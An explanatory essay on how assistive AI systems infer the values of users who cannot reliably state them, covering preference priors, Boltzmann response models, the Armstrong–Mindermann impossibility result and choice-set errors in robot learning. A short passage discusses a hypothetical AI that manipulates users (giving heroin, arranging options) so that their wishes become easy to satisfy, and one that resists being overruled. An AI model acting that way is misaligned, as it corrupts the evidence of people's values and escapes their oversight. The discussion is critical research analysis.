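# Learning the values of users who cannot reliably state them: preference priors for assistive systems

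## What a preference prior is, and when it decides the outcome

Preference learning is the area of AI research that tries to infer what people value from what they say and do. Most of its methods assume that people can supply usable evidence, such as a clear answer or a competent demonstration, but many people who need assistance cannot. A person with a severe tremor may push a robot arm the wrong way, and a person with advanced dementia may say yes to two incompatible plans.

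A system that helps someone who cannot reliably state their values has to rely on more than the signals it gets on the day. A *preference prior* is the set of probabilities the system assigns to the user's possible values before it sees those signals. It may be based on surveys of other people, the user's own earlier life, relatives' reports or general knowledge of what people tend to like. The prior soon stops mattering if the user's signals are strong, but if they are weak, it can determine what the system does almost regardless of what the user does, so it matters a great deal whose preferences went into it.

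### Four kinds of user

How to interpret a weak signal depends on why it is weak. Some users know what they want but cannot express it accurately, which may be because of a physical limitation or because they misunderstand the machine. Reddy (2022), in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, models people who have a clear goal but act badly because they misjudge how the controls work. In one experiment, people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Reddy's software searched for the game physics under which their clumsy play would have made the most sense, and found that the players were acting as if the game were slower than it was. When the software translated their apparent intentions into actions suited to the real physics, they landed more often and crashed less.

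Other users do not yet know what they want. Someone who has just moved into supported housing or started eating with a robotic feeding arm learns what they like by trying things, so their early choices may be guesses rather than settled preferences.

People with dementia, and people left unconscious by an accident, could once say what they wanted but no longer can. Their letters, habits and sometimes written instructions are evidence of what they wanted, though that evidence may no longer apply. People who never had a dependable way to say what they want leave no such record. Some of them may never have had the understanding that a decision requires, while others may have had it all along but no way to show it, and the two groups can look the same to an observer.

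### Bayes' rule, with tea and coffee

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a prior with a signal. In words: the probability that a person holds a certain value, once a signal has come in, is proportional to the probability beforehand multiplied by how probable that signal would be from someone who did hold that value. In symbols, with v for a possible value and s for the signal:

P(v | s) = P(s | v) × P(v) / P(s)

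P(v) is the prior. P(s | v) comes from the *response model*, the assumed link between a user's values and what the user says or does, including any errors. P(v | s) is the *posterior*, the probability the system assigns to v after observing s. P(s) is the overall probability of the signal across all the values the user might hold, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose 80% of residents in a care home prefer tea and the rest prefer coffee, so a system's prior for a new resident is 80% tea and 20% coffee. The resident says "coffee". If residents' reports are right 90% of the time, a coffee drinker says "coffee" with probability 0.9 and a tea drinker says it with probability 0.1. The posterior for coffee is 0.2 × 0.9 divided by (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), which is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. A system that follows the more likely preference therefore makes coffee. If reports are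 right only 60% of the time, the posterior for coffee is 0.12 / 0.44, or 27%, and the same system makes tea even though the resident asked for coffee.

Odds make the mechanism easier to see. The prior odds of coffee against tea are 1 to 4. A report that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 9 (0.9 / 0.1), while one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4). To overturn this prior in one go a report has to multiply the odds by more than 4, which means being right more than 80% of the time. Below that figure the prior decides. Weaker reports can still overturn it by accumulating:

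| Consistent reports of "coffee" | Coffee, if reports are 60% reliable | Coffee, if reports are 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 27% | 69% |
| Two | 36% | 95% |
| Three | 46% | 99% |
| Four | 56% | over 99% |

So four reports at 60% are enough, provided that their errors are independent. People's errors often are not independent, because some users repeat the last option they heard. If staff always ask "tea or coffee?", such a user answers "coffee" whichever drink they prefer. Their answers therefore provide no evidence, and the probability that they prefer coffee stays at 20% however many times they answer. Asking "coffee or tea?" exposes the habit, because the user then answers "tea".

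In practice the system will not know whether a user has the habit. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the user does, regardless of which drink they prefer, and assumes that a user without the habit answers correctly 60% of the time. If the user then answers "coffee" four times, with coffee named last each time, the probability that they prefer coffee rises only from 20% to 22%. The probability that they have the habit rises much more, from 50% to 96%, because a user without it would seldom be so consistent. If staff had named coffee first on two of the four occasions, the same four answers would have ruled out the habit and raised the probability of coffee to 56%.

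### The response model

The choice between tea and coffee has only two options, but most tasks have many possible outcomes, which a person values to different degrees. Researchers represent these degrees with a *reward function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the user values it. The prior then gives the probability of each possible reward function, and the response model gives the probability that a person with a given reward function will take each available action.

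The usual answer is the *Boltzmann model*, in which better options are chosen more often. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a form that covers many types of behaviour at once. With r for the reward function, c for the option the person took and C for the *choice set*, the options the person had:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in C

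The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, so choices give no information about the reward function. As β grows very large, the probability that the person takes the best option approaches certainty, and each choice rules out any reward function under which another option would have been better. In the tea example, if the preferred drink is worth one unit more than the other, 90% reliability corresponds to a β of about 2.2 and 60% to about 0.4.

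Unlike the tea example, the formula assumes that errors become rarer as more is at stake, because the probability of each choice depends on β multiplied by the difference in reward. With the same β, a user who picks the better drink 60% of the time would pick correctly 88% of the time if the difference were five times as large. That is plausible for someone who answers carelessly when they do not much mind, but much less plausible for someone with a tremor, which does not fade when the choice is important. A single β may therefore lead the system to misread the most important choices of users who know what they want but cannot show it. The set C also has to contain only what the particular user is able to do.

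Jeon and colleagues justify the model by assuming that a person settles for options that are good enough on average, and otherwise assuming as little as possible about how that person chooses. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward) and derives it from a short list of axioms. Under the central axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, how often a chooser picks one option relative to another should not depend on what else is on offer. Pitis offers this as a standard for designing artificial agents, so the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way, and the axiom fails where options resemble one another. For example, a resident who likes tea and coffee equally might ask for each half the time. If the menu gains a second,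 nearly identical tea, the formula predicts tea two times in three, although the resident's tastes have not changed. If the resident still chose coffee half the time, a system that relied on the formula would wrongly infer that they preferred coffee.

The Boltzmann model also leaves out learning, because it describes a person who imperfectly pursues fixed values. To cover users who are still finding out what they like, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds the assumption that the user acts on a running estimate of their own reward function, and that the total error in this estimate grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error shrinks towards zero. Under that assumption, later choices deserve more weight than early ones. A system with a fixed β would weight them equally, so a newcomer's experiments would count too heavily in its estimate of their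 values.

Users may also be inconsistent because they cannot compare the options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who has to choose between such options will look irrational to an observer, because they may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A Boltzmann model would represent this as a low β, meaning unreliability, when the truthful answer was "neither is better". A user who can only reply yes or no may be unable to give that answer. Collecting more behaviour cannot settle these choices about the response model, because the same behaviour provably always fits more than one combination of values and errors.

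### Where priors and signals come from

A prior can draw on other people's data, the user's own past, carers and general knowledge. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes medical proposals for using the first two. One would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and match an incapacitated patient to respondents of similar age, education, religion and so on. The other would train a language model on the patient's own emails, social media posts and health records. Data about other people is easier to gather but may be wrong about this user, and data from the user's own past may be out of date. Carers often know more than any record contains, but their reports mix the user's wishes with their own interpretation of them. General knowledge, such as that nobody wants a scalding drink, covers situations on which nobody has collected data, but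 it pulls the prior for every user towards the typical user.

The signals are statements, choices, movements and reactions. Jeon and colleagues treat a wide range of them as choices from a set. Somebody who pushes a robot arm aside has chosen that push over all the other pushes they could have given. Somebody who hits the off switch has chosen stopping over carrying on, which is evidence that they valued stopping more than whatever the robot was about to do. Involuntary reactions fit this scheme less easily because the person does not choose them. A carer can learn a good deal from a grimace, but a response model for it has to come from another source, usually people who know what that grimace has meant before.

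The prior and the signals may rest on the same evidence. For example, a carer may believe that a resident likes coffee because the resident keeps saying so. A system that uses the carer's belief as its prior and the resident's answers as its signals then counts those answers twice, so the arithmetic for four independent reports does not apply here either.

### Acting on the posterior

The best action depends on how harmful each mistake would be, as well as on how likely each preference is. Suppose an assistant clearing a room finds a box of old letters. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner wants them gone and a 30% chance that the owner wants to keep them. On some scale of harm, throwing out letters the owner wanted counts as 10, and keeping letters the owner didn't want counts as 2. The expected loss of an action is the sum of the harms it could cause, each multiplied by its probability.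 This is 0.3 × 10 = 3 for throwing the letters out and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for keeping them. The assistant should therefore keep the letters, although it thinks the owner probably wants them gone. Given these harms, it should throw them out only if the probability that the owner wants them gone is above about 83%.

This is why a system needs the whole posterior and not just its best guess. Benavoli and colleagues reach a related result in a model where an assistant can act at once or defer to a person who can switch it off. If the person is perfectly rational, the assistant always leaves them in charge. If the person makes mistakes, the assistant stays under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they value. An assistant that works from a single best guess has no reason to let a user who makes such mistakes overrule it, and every user discussed here makes them.

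The assistant also has to estimate the losses, such as how much it would hurt the owner to lose the letters. These depend on the owner's values, which the assistant does not know and will probably fill in from the same prior. The prior can therefore decide the outcome through the losses as well as the probabilities.

### Capacity, surrogates and the two standards

Hospitals and courts had rules for deciding on behalf of people who cannot speak for themselves long before anyone proposed using machines to predict their preferences. *Decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision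 by any means. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so a person may be able to choose lunch but not choose between two operations. Retaining the information briefly can be enough, and nobody may infer incapacity merely from age, appearance or a diagnosis.

Very few people fail the last part of the test, communication. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of locked-in syndrome, a very rare condition that can leave understanding intact but take away nearly all movement. Someone who can still blink for yes or no passes this part of the test. Someone who cannot communicate at all counts as unable to decide, however clear their thinking. For a user who knows what they want, legal capacity may therefore depend on being able to blink, and a better communication device can change whether they have it.

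When a patient lacks decision-making capacity, a *surrogate*, often a relative, decides for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* distinguishes two standards for these decisions. Under *substituted judgment*, the surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen with capacity. Under *best interests*, the surrogate chooses what would benefit the patient most. In the orthodox view, the surrogate first follows any *advance directive*, a document in which the patient, while they had capacity, set out their wishes for when they lost it. If there is no directive, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, based on the patient's past values and decisions. Best interests applies if the patient never had capacity or left too little evidence of what they would have chosen.

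The two standards give a preference prior different things to estimate. Even a perfect prediction of what a patient would have chosen may not show what is in their best interests, because people sometimes choose what harms them. The contrast is less sharp in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who never had capacity may still care deeply about painting or about particular people, and that a surrogate acting in their interests has to reconstruct that point of view instead of asking what a "reasonable person" would want. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a best-interests decision must take account of the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the values that would have influenced them, and the views of carers where it is practicable and appropriate to consult them. The Act gives no weights for combining these, so a response model would have to supply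 them.

Advance directives are also hard to handle with Bayes' rule. Funer and Hempeler take up an argument by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock that a directive is an act of deciding as well as evidence of a preference. On that view, it is morally wrong for a system to treat a directive as one more signal that enough survey data can outweigh, even if the system's prediction is right.

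### How many hospital patients lack capacity

Funer and Hempeler estimate that roughly a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity when key medical decisions are due. The pooled studies agree fairly well. *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (2011), a review that left out people with severe mental illness, found that 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity, against 2.8% of healthy older people. *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015) found 34% across medical settings, with a confidence interval from 25% to 44%. *Mental Capacity for Medical Treatment Decisions in Medical and Surgical Hospital Inpatients* (Murphy, 2019) found 27.7% among 300 patients in Ireland. Psychiatric estimates are less settled. Lepping and colleagues give 45%, while *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of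 patients* cites another review with a median of 29% and notes that the underlying studies differ considerably in design.

Most of the decisions at issue are more ordinary than the word "incapacity" suggests. Gan, Riley and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making capacity in older medical in-patients*, followed 892 patients with an average age of about 83. Staff assessed the capacity of 16% of them, and found it lacking in 61% of the assessments. Nearly half of the assessments concerned discharge planning, and 29% concerned treatment. Delirium, a confused state that often passes, was the most common setting for a finding of incapacity, so the Act's duty to consider whether and when a person is likely to regain capacity matters in practice.

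In the 2011 review, clinicians also recognised incapacity in only 42% of the patients who had it, but their judgment that a patient lacked capacity multiplied the odds of incapacity by 7.9. An assistive system could apply Bayes' rule to these figures. If the initial probability of incapacity is 26%, a clinician's judgment that the patient lacks capacity raises it to about 74%. If the clinician has raised no concern, it falls only to about 18%. A system that treated every unflagged patient as a reliable reporter of their own wishes would use the wrong response model for more than one in six of them.

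## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observation alone cannot show which of a person's actions are mistakes. The result applies to anyone who might act irrationally, but it matters most for users who make many mistakes, because a system has to attribute more of their actions to error.

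### A person as a planner plus a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person in two parts. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The *planner*, p, turns R into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. This behaviour is described by a *policy*, π, which gives the person's action in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees π and wants to know R.

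The difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. An observer who knew a person's policy perfectly, and knew how the world responds to each action, could already predict everything the person will do, so further watching would add nothing. The observer would still have to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Suppose a resident always takes the drink on the right of a tray, even after a carer swaps the tea and the coffee. The swap, like reversing the order of a question, rules out a competent coffee lover but leaves at least four explanations:

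| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants whatever is on the right | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for reaching right, 0 for reaching left | Leaving the resident to it |
| Reaches right from habit and does not mind which drink comes | Reaches right whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Chooses against their own wishes | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for reaching right, 0 for reaching left | Handing over the drink on the left |
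| Reaches right from habit but likes coffee | Reaches right whatever the rewards are | 1 for coffee, 0 for tea | Handing over the coffee |

All four explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, which most people would call a habit. Swapping the drinks shows only that the resident's choice depends on position, not whether the resident wants it to depend on position.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

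Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises the table. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. In the example, this planner always reaches right, which is compatible with loving coffee, loving tea or hating both. The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so. An observer who assumes the wrong planner may therefore still find a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly, and have no sign of the mistake.

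The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To update on a policy, a system needs the probability of that policy given each reward function:

P(π | R) = sum of P(π | R, p) × P(p) over every planner p

Behaviour does not determine P(p), the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. Here the extra premise, which they call a *normative assumption*, is about what the person is likely to value or what counts as a mistake.

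Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is that doubling every reward changes no choice, which is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. The second is that behaviour in a few situations may fit several reward functions, as it did before the carer swapped the drinks. Watching the person in more situations can resolve this if they are competent, but may not if they might be making mistakes.

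The potential cost is large. The *regret* of an assistant's policy a, if the true reward function is R, is the value the assistant could have achieved minus the value it did achieve:

Regret(a, R) = best possible value under R − value of a under R

Armstrong and Mindermann use Everitt and colleagues' result that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. This is because every reward function has an opposite. Take the reward function under which the worst mistake causes the most regret, and reverse its signs. The assistant's regrets under the two functions always add up to the gap between the best and worst outcomes, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more. If the assistant has to choose between two drinks worth 1 and −1, the wrong choice gives a regret of 2. An assistant that tosses a coin has an expected regret of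 1 whichever drink is the good one. Without an assumption about the planner, no assistant can guarantee better than that, even after watching the resident for years.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Theorems of this kind often lose their force once the observer favours simple explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a prior penalising complexity does not rule out the explanation of reaching right in order to lose, even though it looks contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

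Their argument has two steps. First, anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the behaviour can recover the policy by running one on the other. That takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Second, a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of three "degenerate" explanations:

- an indifferent planner, which follows the policy whatever the rewards are, with a reward of 0 for everything
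- a greedy planner, which takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the lowest immediate reward, with the greedy planner's rewards reversed

These are the first three rows of the table. Each is at most a small constant more complex than the simplest explanation, so favouring simpler explanations cannot rule them out.

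The same trick works when a planner and reward function describe the resident correctly. If we reverse every reward and have the planner reverse them back before acting, the predicted behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer, but it now describes a resident who hates everything they actually like. A system that favours simpler explanations therefore has almost no reason to prefer the true reward function to its exact opposite.

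Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. In the example, nothing the resident does depends on a liking for coffee, so an explanation that includes it has to add information that the behaviour does not contain. Real biases take much more detail to describe. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to include such differences. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the failure of past attempts to find a simple rule. If it is right, a simplicity prior favours the degenerate explanations. Such a prior typically halves the probability for each extra bit of program, so an explanation that needs 20 more bits starts out about a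 million times less probable. All the explanations predict the behaviour perfectly, so observing it never changes those odds.

Program length depends on the programming language, so somebody could in principle avoid the problem by designing a language in which the correct description of the resident is the single symbol "0". But to design it, they would already have to know the correct description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign have short programs, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also show that the problem remains when a program's running time is counted as well as its length.

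### Assuming particular mistakes

The theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, or only that the explanation is simple. It does not show that inference fails when the observer is given defensible assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann call the result "no reason for despair".

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already tried this. They assumed that people make two kinds of mistake, and inferred the mistakes and the preferences together. One kind is a false belief, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. The other is giving in to temptation, which they represented by multiplying the value of a reward d days away by 1 / (1 + kd), where a higher k means a more impatient person. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow (discounted values of 100 and 55), but prefers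 $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (3.44 and 3.23). This person would plan to wait for the $110, then take the $100 when day 30 arrived.

In Evans and colleagues' main example, someone walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop they pass. A system that only counted visits would infer that the person preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model also allows for the possibility that the person prefers the café but did not foresee the temptation. It starts with uniform priors over a range of preferences, beliefs, levels of impatience and amounts of random error, then updates them all based on the route taken.

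Two experiments compared the model with human judges. In the first, 50 people saw three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café after a long detour around a doughnut shop. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the judges said the walker did. A version of the model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations of a single walk. False beliefs and plain preferences came up more often than temptation, and the model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

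The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points on the 54%, while a standard calculation for 50 people gives about 14. Either margin includes an even split. More importantly, the walker was a drawing with no true preferences to recover. The experiments suggest that the model's assumptions resemble people's, but cannot show that they are correct. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority.

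A designer could treat the tray in the same way. Suppose a less rigid resident takes the drink on the right 90% of the time when it is coffee and 70% of the time when it is tea. Let b be the resident's pull towards the right and d their liking for coffee over tea. In a Boltzmann model with β set to 1, the log-odds of reaching right are b + d when coffee is on the right and b − d when tea is. The two percentages give log-odds of 2.20 and 0.85, so b is about 1.5 and d about 0.7. The resident prefers coffee and, without the pull, would choose it about two times in three.

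That conclusion holds only if the pull is an error. If reaching left hurts, the pull reflects something the resident values, and an assistant that guided their hand to coffee on the left would make them worse off. The percentages would be the same whether the pull came from error or pain, so the designer has to learn about the pain in some other way. And if the resident always reaches right, as in the original example, the choices cannot reveal d at all, and the estimate depends on the prior.

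More recent work models other sources of error. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates users who act sensibly on what they remember but forget things at a fixed rate. Each user has to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching object at one of two exits. Users with poor memories go back to check, and users with no memory guess. The system used these movements to estimate how forgetful each user was, and the error in its estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps. An assistant built on the method mostly left users with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and gave more direct instructions to those who would forget a reminder at once.

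This could matter for people with memory loss, whose repeated checking of a place might otherwise be mistaken for liking it. But Zhu and colleagues solve only half of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann pose, because their system infers the user's planner from a known reward function. The system is also given a model of how the user forgets, with only the rate left to infer, and the users are simulations that forget exactly as this model assumes.

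Errors of attention raise a similar problem. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses simulated drivers who pay too much or too little attention to ice, traffic cones and parked cars. A driver who overlooks ice can look like one who does not mind it. The paper compares its method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Even with extra parameters, including a reward for driving on ice between cones, inverse reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to recover decisions shaped by limited attention.

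### Where normative assumptions could come from

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong argues in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that this is possible because people share normative assumptions, for example that being drunk impairs judgment. He describes learning values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". In his view, researchers can extract the assumptions that people already use instead of deriving the right ones from first principles.

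A commenter on the essay objects that this only moves the problem. People's rules for judging each other's preferences are also hidden behind their behaviour, so the same theorem applies to those rules. People's judgments can also be wrong, and a system that copied their rules would copy the errors. Armstrong accepts that extracting the rules is no easier than extracting the preferences, but thinks both are possible by looking inside the brain. Two people might behave identically while one imagines an outcome as good and the other imagines it as bad. The theorem is only about behaviour, so it does not rule out telling them apart by looking at their brains. The commenter doubts that neuroscience will make this possible within ten years, and points out that somebody would still have to decide which brain processes count as values.

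Another possible source is the person. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes that something counts as a bias only if the person agrees, at some level, that it is one. Procrastination would then be a bias in somebody who wishes they did not do it, but a preference in somebody who is happy to put things off. The carer could ask the resident with the tray whether they mind always ending up with the drink on the right. This approach is attractive because it leaves the judgment to the person whose values are at stake, but it requires a dependable answer to a harder question than "tea or coffee?". When a user cannot give one, other people have to decide what counts as a mistake, and assumptions that work for most people may not suit someone whose movements and reactions are unusual.

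Armstrong goes further in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, arguing that the commonly suggested prior over human preferences is of little use by itself, because almost the whole problem lies in the rule for updating it. The system needs a joint prior over reward functions and the behaviour each would produce. This joint prior is a response model as well as a preference prior, and it has to contain the normative assumptions.

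The updating rule also affects what a system has reason to do. Armstrong's example is an AI that assumes people know what they want and pursue it with some random error. If it gives someone heroin and they ask for more, it concludes that they value heroin, which is an easy wish to satisfy. An assistant that assumed users want whatever they reach for could likewise put the easiest drink to make on the right of the tray. A commenter replies that a well-designed system would not deliberately manipulate its evidence, because it would be trying to satisfy a reward function that was fixed before it acted. That answers the worry about deliberate manipulation, but the commenter accepts that a system with the wrong response model would still learn the wrong preferences and act on them.

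### How much a slightly wrong response model matters

No response model will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. The model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates none. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best behaviour as long as the person's best action in each situation is also their most frequent one. The resident who likes coffee but takes tea 70% of the time when the tea is on the right does not meet that condition.

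A system that uses the Boltzmann model can recover the person's full ranking of possible behaviours, and not only the best one, if the model's only error is a wrong value of β. No other error in the model allows this. This result assumes that the system knows the person's policy exactly. With only a few signals, a wrong β can still change the decision, as in the earlier tea and coffee example.

Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about how much the person discounts later rewards or about how actions affect the world. Reddy's Lunar Lander players, who acted as if the game were slower than it was, show how the second error can arise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that however small the error in either assumption, the inferred reward function can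 be almost unrelated to the true one. Two years earlier, they had expected a nearly correct assumption to give a nearly correct answer. Tiny differences between the person's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts can be just as damaging.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a tiny error in the response model can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards, but their proof uses an imaginary person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the system happens to observe. They regard this as unlikely in practice. If behaviour instead responds smoothly to rewards, so that making chocolate more rewarding never pushes someone towards vanilla, they prove a limit:

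expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the response model

A better response model then lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred rewards. The constant c depends on how strongly behaviour responds to rewards. If a person's choices hardly change with their values, c is close to zero and the bound is too loose to be useful, so the guarantee is weakest for the users who most need help.

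Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated biases and on 10 people playing Lunar Lander. As the response model came closer to the players' real behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell, and small errors in the model did little harm. The Lunar Lander test was easy, since the only unknown was the location of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for coffee are very close by that measure, but an agent maximising the first would get coffee and an agent maximising the second would avoid it.

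The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask what a system can guarantee in the worst case, while Hong and colleagues ask what happens on average if behaviour is smooth. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions may remove some of the worst cases, provided that the true reward function is not excluded. For assistive systems, I would not rely on the average case alone, because their users differ most from the people on whom designers usually test their models.

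In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model badly damaged inferences about preferences in simulated tasks, including a driving task. Knowing the right type of irrationality often made the inferences much better, even when the assumed strength was wrong. A designer who knows that the resident is drawn to the right, but not how strongly, is therefore much better placed than one who treats every odd choice as random error. A carer or therapist can often name the type of mistake before the system has observed anything.

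## A robot arm taught by users who cannot show what they want

When people steer a robot arm with a joystick, a designer can often predict that their mistakes will come from the limits of their hands and of the joystick. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, propose a way to allow for those limits. In their main example, a user wants to teach an assistive arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but cannot coordinate its many joints through a simple joystick well enough to keep the cup level. Every demonstration spills some coffee, so a robot that assumes the demonstrations show what the user wants learns to spill it too.

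### The same spill, read in two ways

When a person teaches a robot arm by demonstration, the choice set contains every path of the arm that this person is able to show. The robot has to estimate that set. Standard inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the user could have shown any path the arm can physically follow. Under that assumption, the spill looks deliberate, because the user could have shown many cleaner paths.

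Jonnavittula and Losey's learning rule applies the Boltzmann model to whole demonstrations. With r for a reward function, D for a set of N demonstrations and C for the robot's estimate of the choice set, it is:

P(r | D, C) ∝ P(r) × exp(β × total reward of the demonstrations under r) / [sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every path c′ in C]^N

The numerator depends on what the user did, and the denominator on what the robot assumes the user could have done instead. An error in the choice set affects only the denominator, but it can still reverse the conclusion.

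Suppose the robot considers two reward functions equally likely. "Upright" rewards the fraction of coffee that stays in the cup, and "spill" rewards the fraction that leaves it. The user's best attempt spills 75%, so it scores 0.25 under "upright" and 0.75 under "spill". Let β be 5. If the robot thinks the user could have spilled nothing, 75% or everything, the probabilities of the demonstration are:

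P(75% | upright) = e^1.25 / (e^5 + e^1.25 + e^0) = 3.5 / 152.9 = 0.023

P(75% | spill) = e^3.75 / (e^0 + e^3.75 + e^5) = 42.5 / 191.9 = 0.22

The robot's belief in "upright" falls from 50% to about 9%. If the robot instead assumes that this user could only have spilled 75% or everything, the e^5 drops out of the first denominator, which leaves 3.5 / 4.5, or 0.78. The probability under "spill" hardly changes, so belief in "upright" rises to about 78%.

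| Spills the robot thinks were possible | Belief in "upright" after one demonstration | After three identical demonstrations | After one, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 75% or 100% | 9% | 0.1% | 41% |
| 75% or 100% | 78% | 98% | 56% |
| 75% only | 50% | 50% | 50% |

More demonstrations make the error worse. If a user shows the robot the same best effort three times, the robot infers with near certainty that they want the coffee on the floor.

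The last column shows why a designer cannot solve the problem by treating the user as unreliable. Lowering β from 5 to 1 weakens the wrong conclusion but does not reverse it, because β describes random error. But this user spills in the same direction every time, because they cannot reach the cleaner paths.

### Which way to be wrong

No robot will estimate a user's choice set exactly, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate users' abilities. Their proofs assume that the user is perfectly rational and always shows the best path available to them, that the robot's estimated set includes whatever the user demonstrated, and that no two paths earn the same reward. Under these assumptions, each demonstration rules out every reward function except those for which it is the best path in the robot's estimated set.

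A robot that overestimates the user can become certain of the wrong reward function. If the set of paths it thinks the user can show includes one the user could never have shown, and that path scores higher than the demonstration under the user's true reward function, the robot rules out the true reward function. This cannot happen to a robot that underestimates the user. Of all the paths the user can show, the demonstration is the best under the true reward function, so it is also the best in any smaller set that contains it, and the robot never rules that function out. At worst, the robot's set contains only the demonstration, and the robot learns nothing because it cannot rule out any reward function.

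Jonnavittula and Losey describe the same contrast in terms of confidence. They compare each robot with an ideal one that knows the true choice set. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the posterior, which is highest when all the reward functions are equally likely. They prove that a robot that overestimates the user's ability is at least as confident as the ideal one, and that a robot that underestimates it is no more confident than the ideal one.

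The argument for underestimating is therefore that learning nothing is better than learning something false. But a robot that has learned nothing still has to act, and it acts on its prior, no matter whose preferences that prior reflects.

The guarantee also depends heavily on perfect rationality. For example, a user who could have kept the cup upright might want to empty it but stop after pouring out 75%. A robot that knew the user could keep the cup upright, pour out 75% or empty it would assign a 9% probability to the user wanting it upright. A robot that underestimated the user and left out the upright option would assign 78%, so it would learn the wrong preference instead of learning nothing. The proofs exclude this case because a perfectly rational user would have emptied the cup completely.

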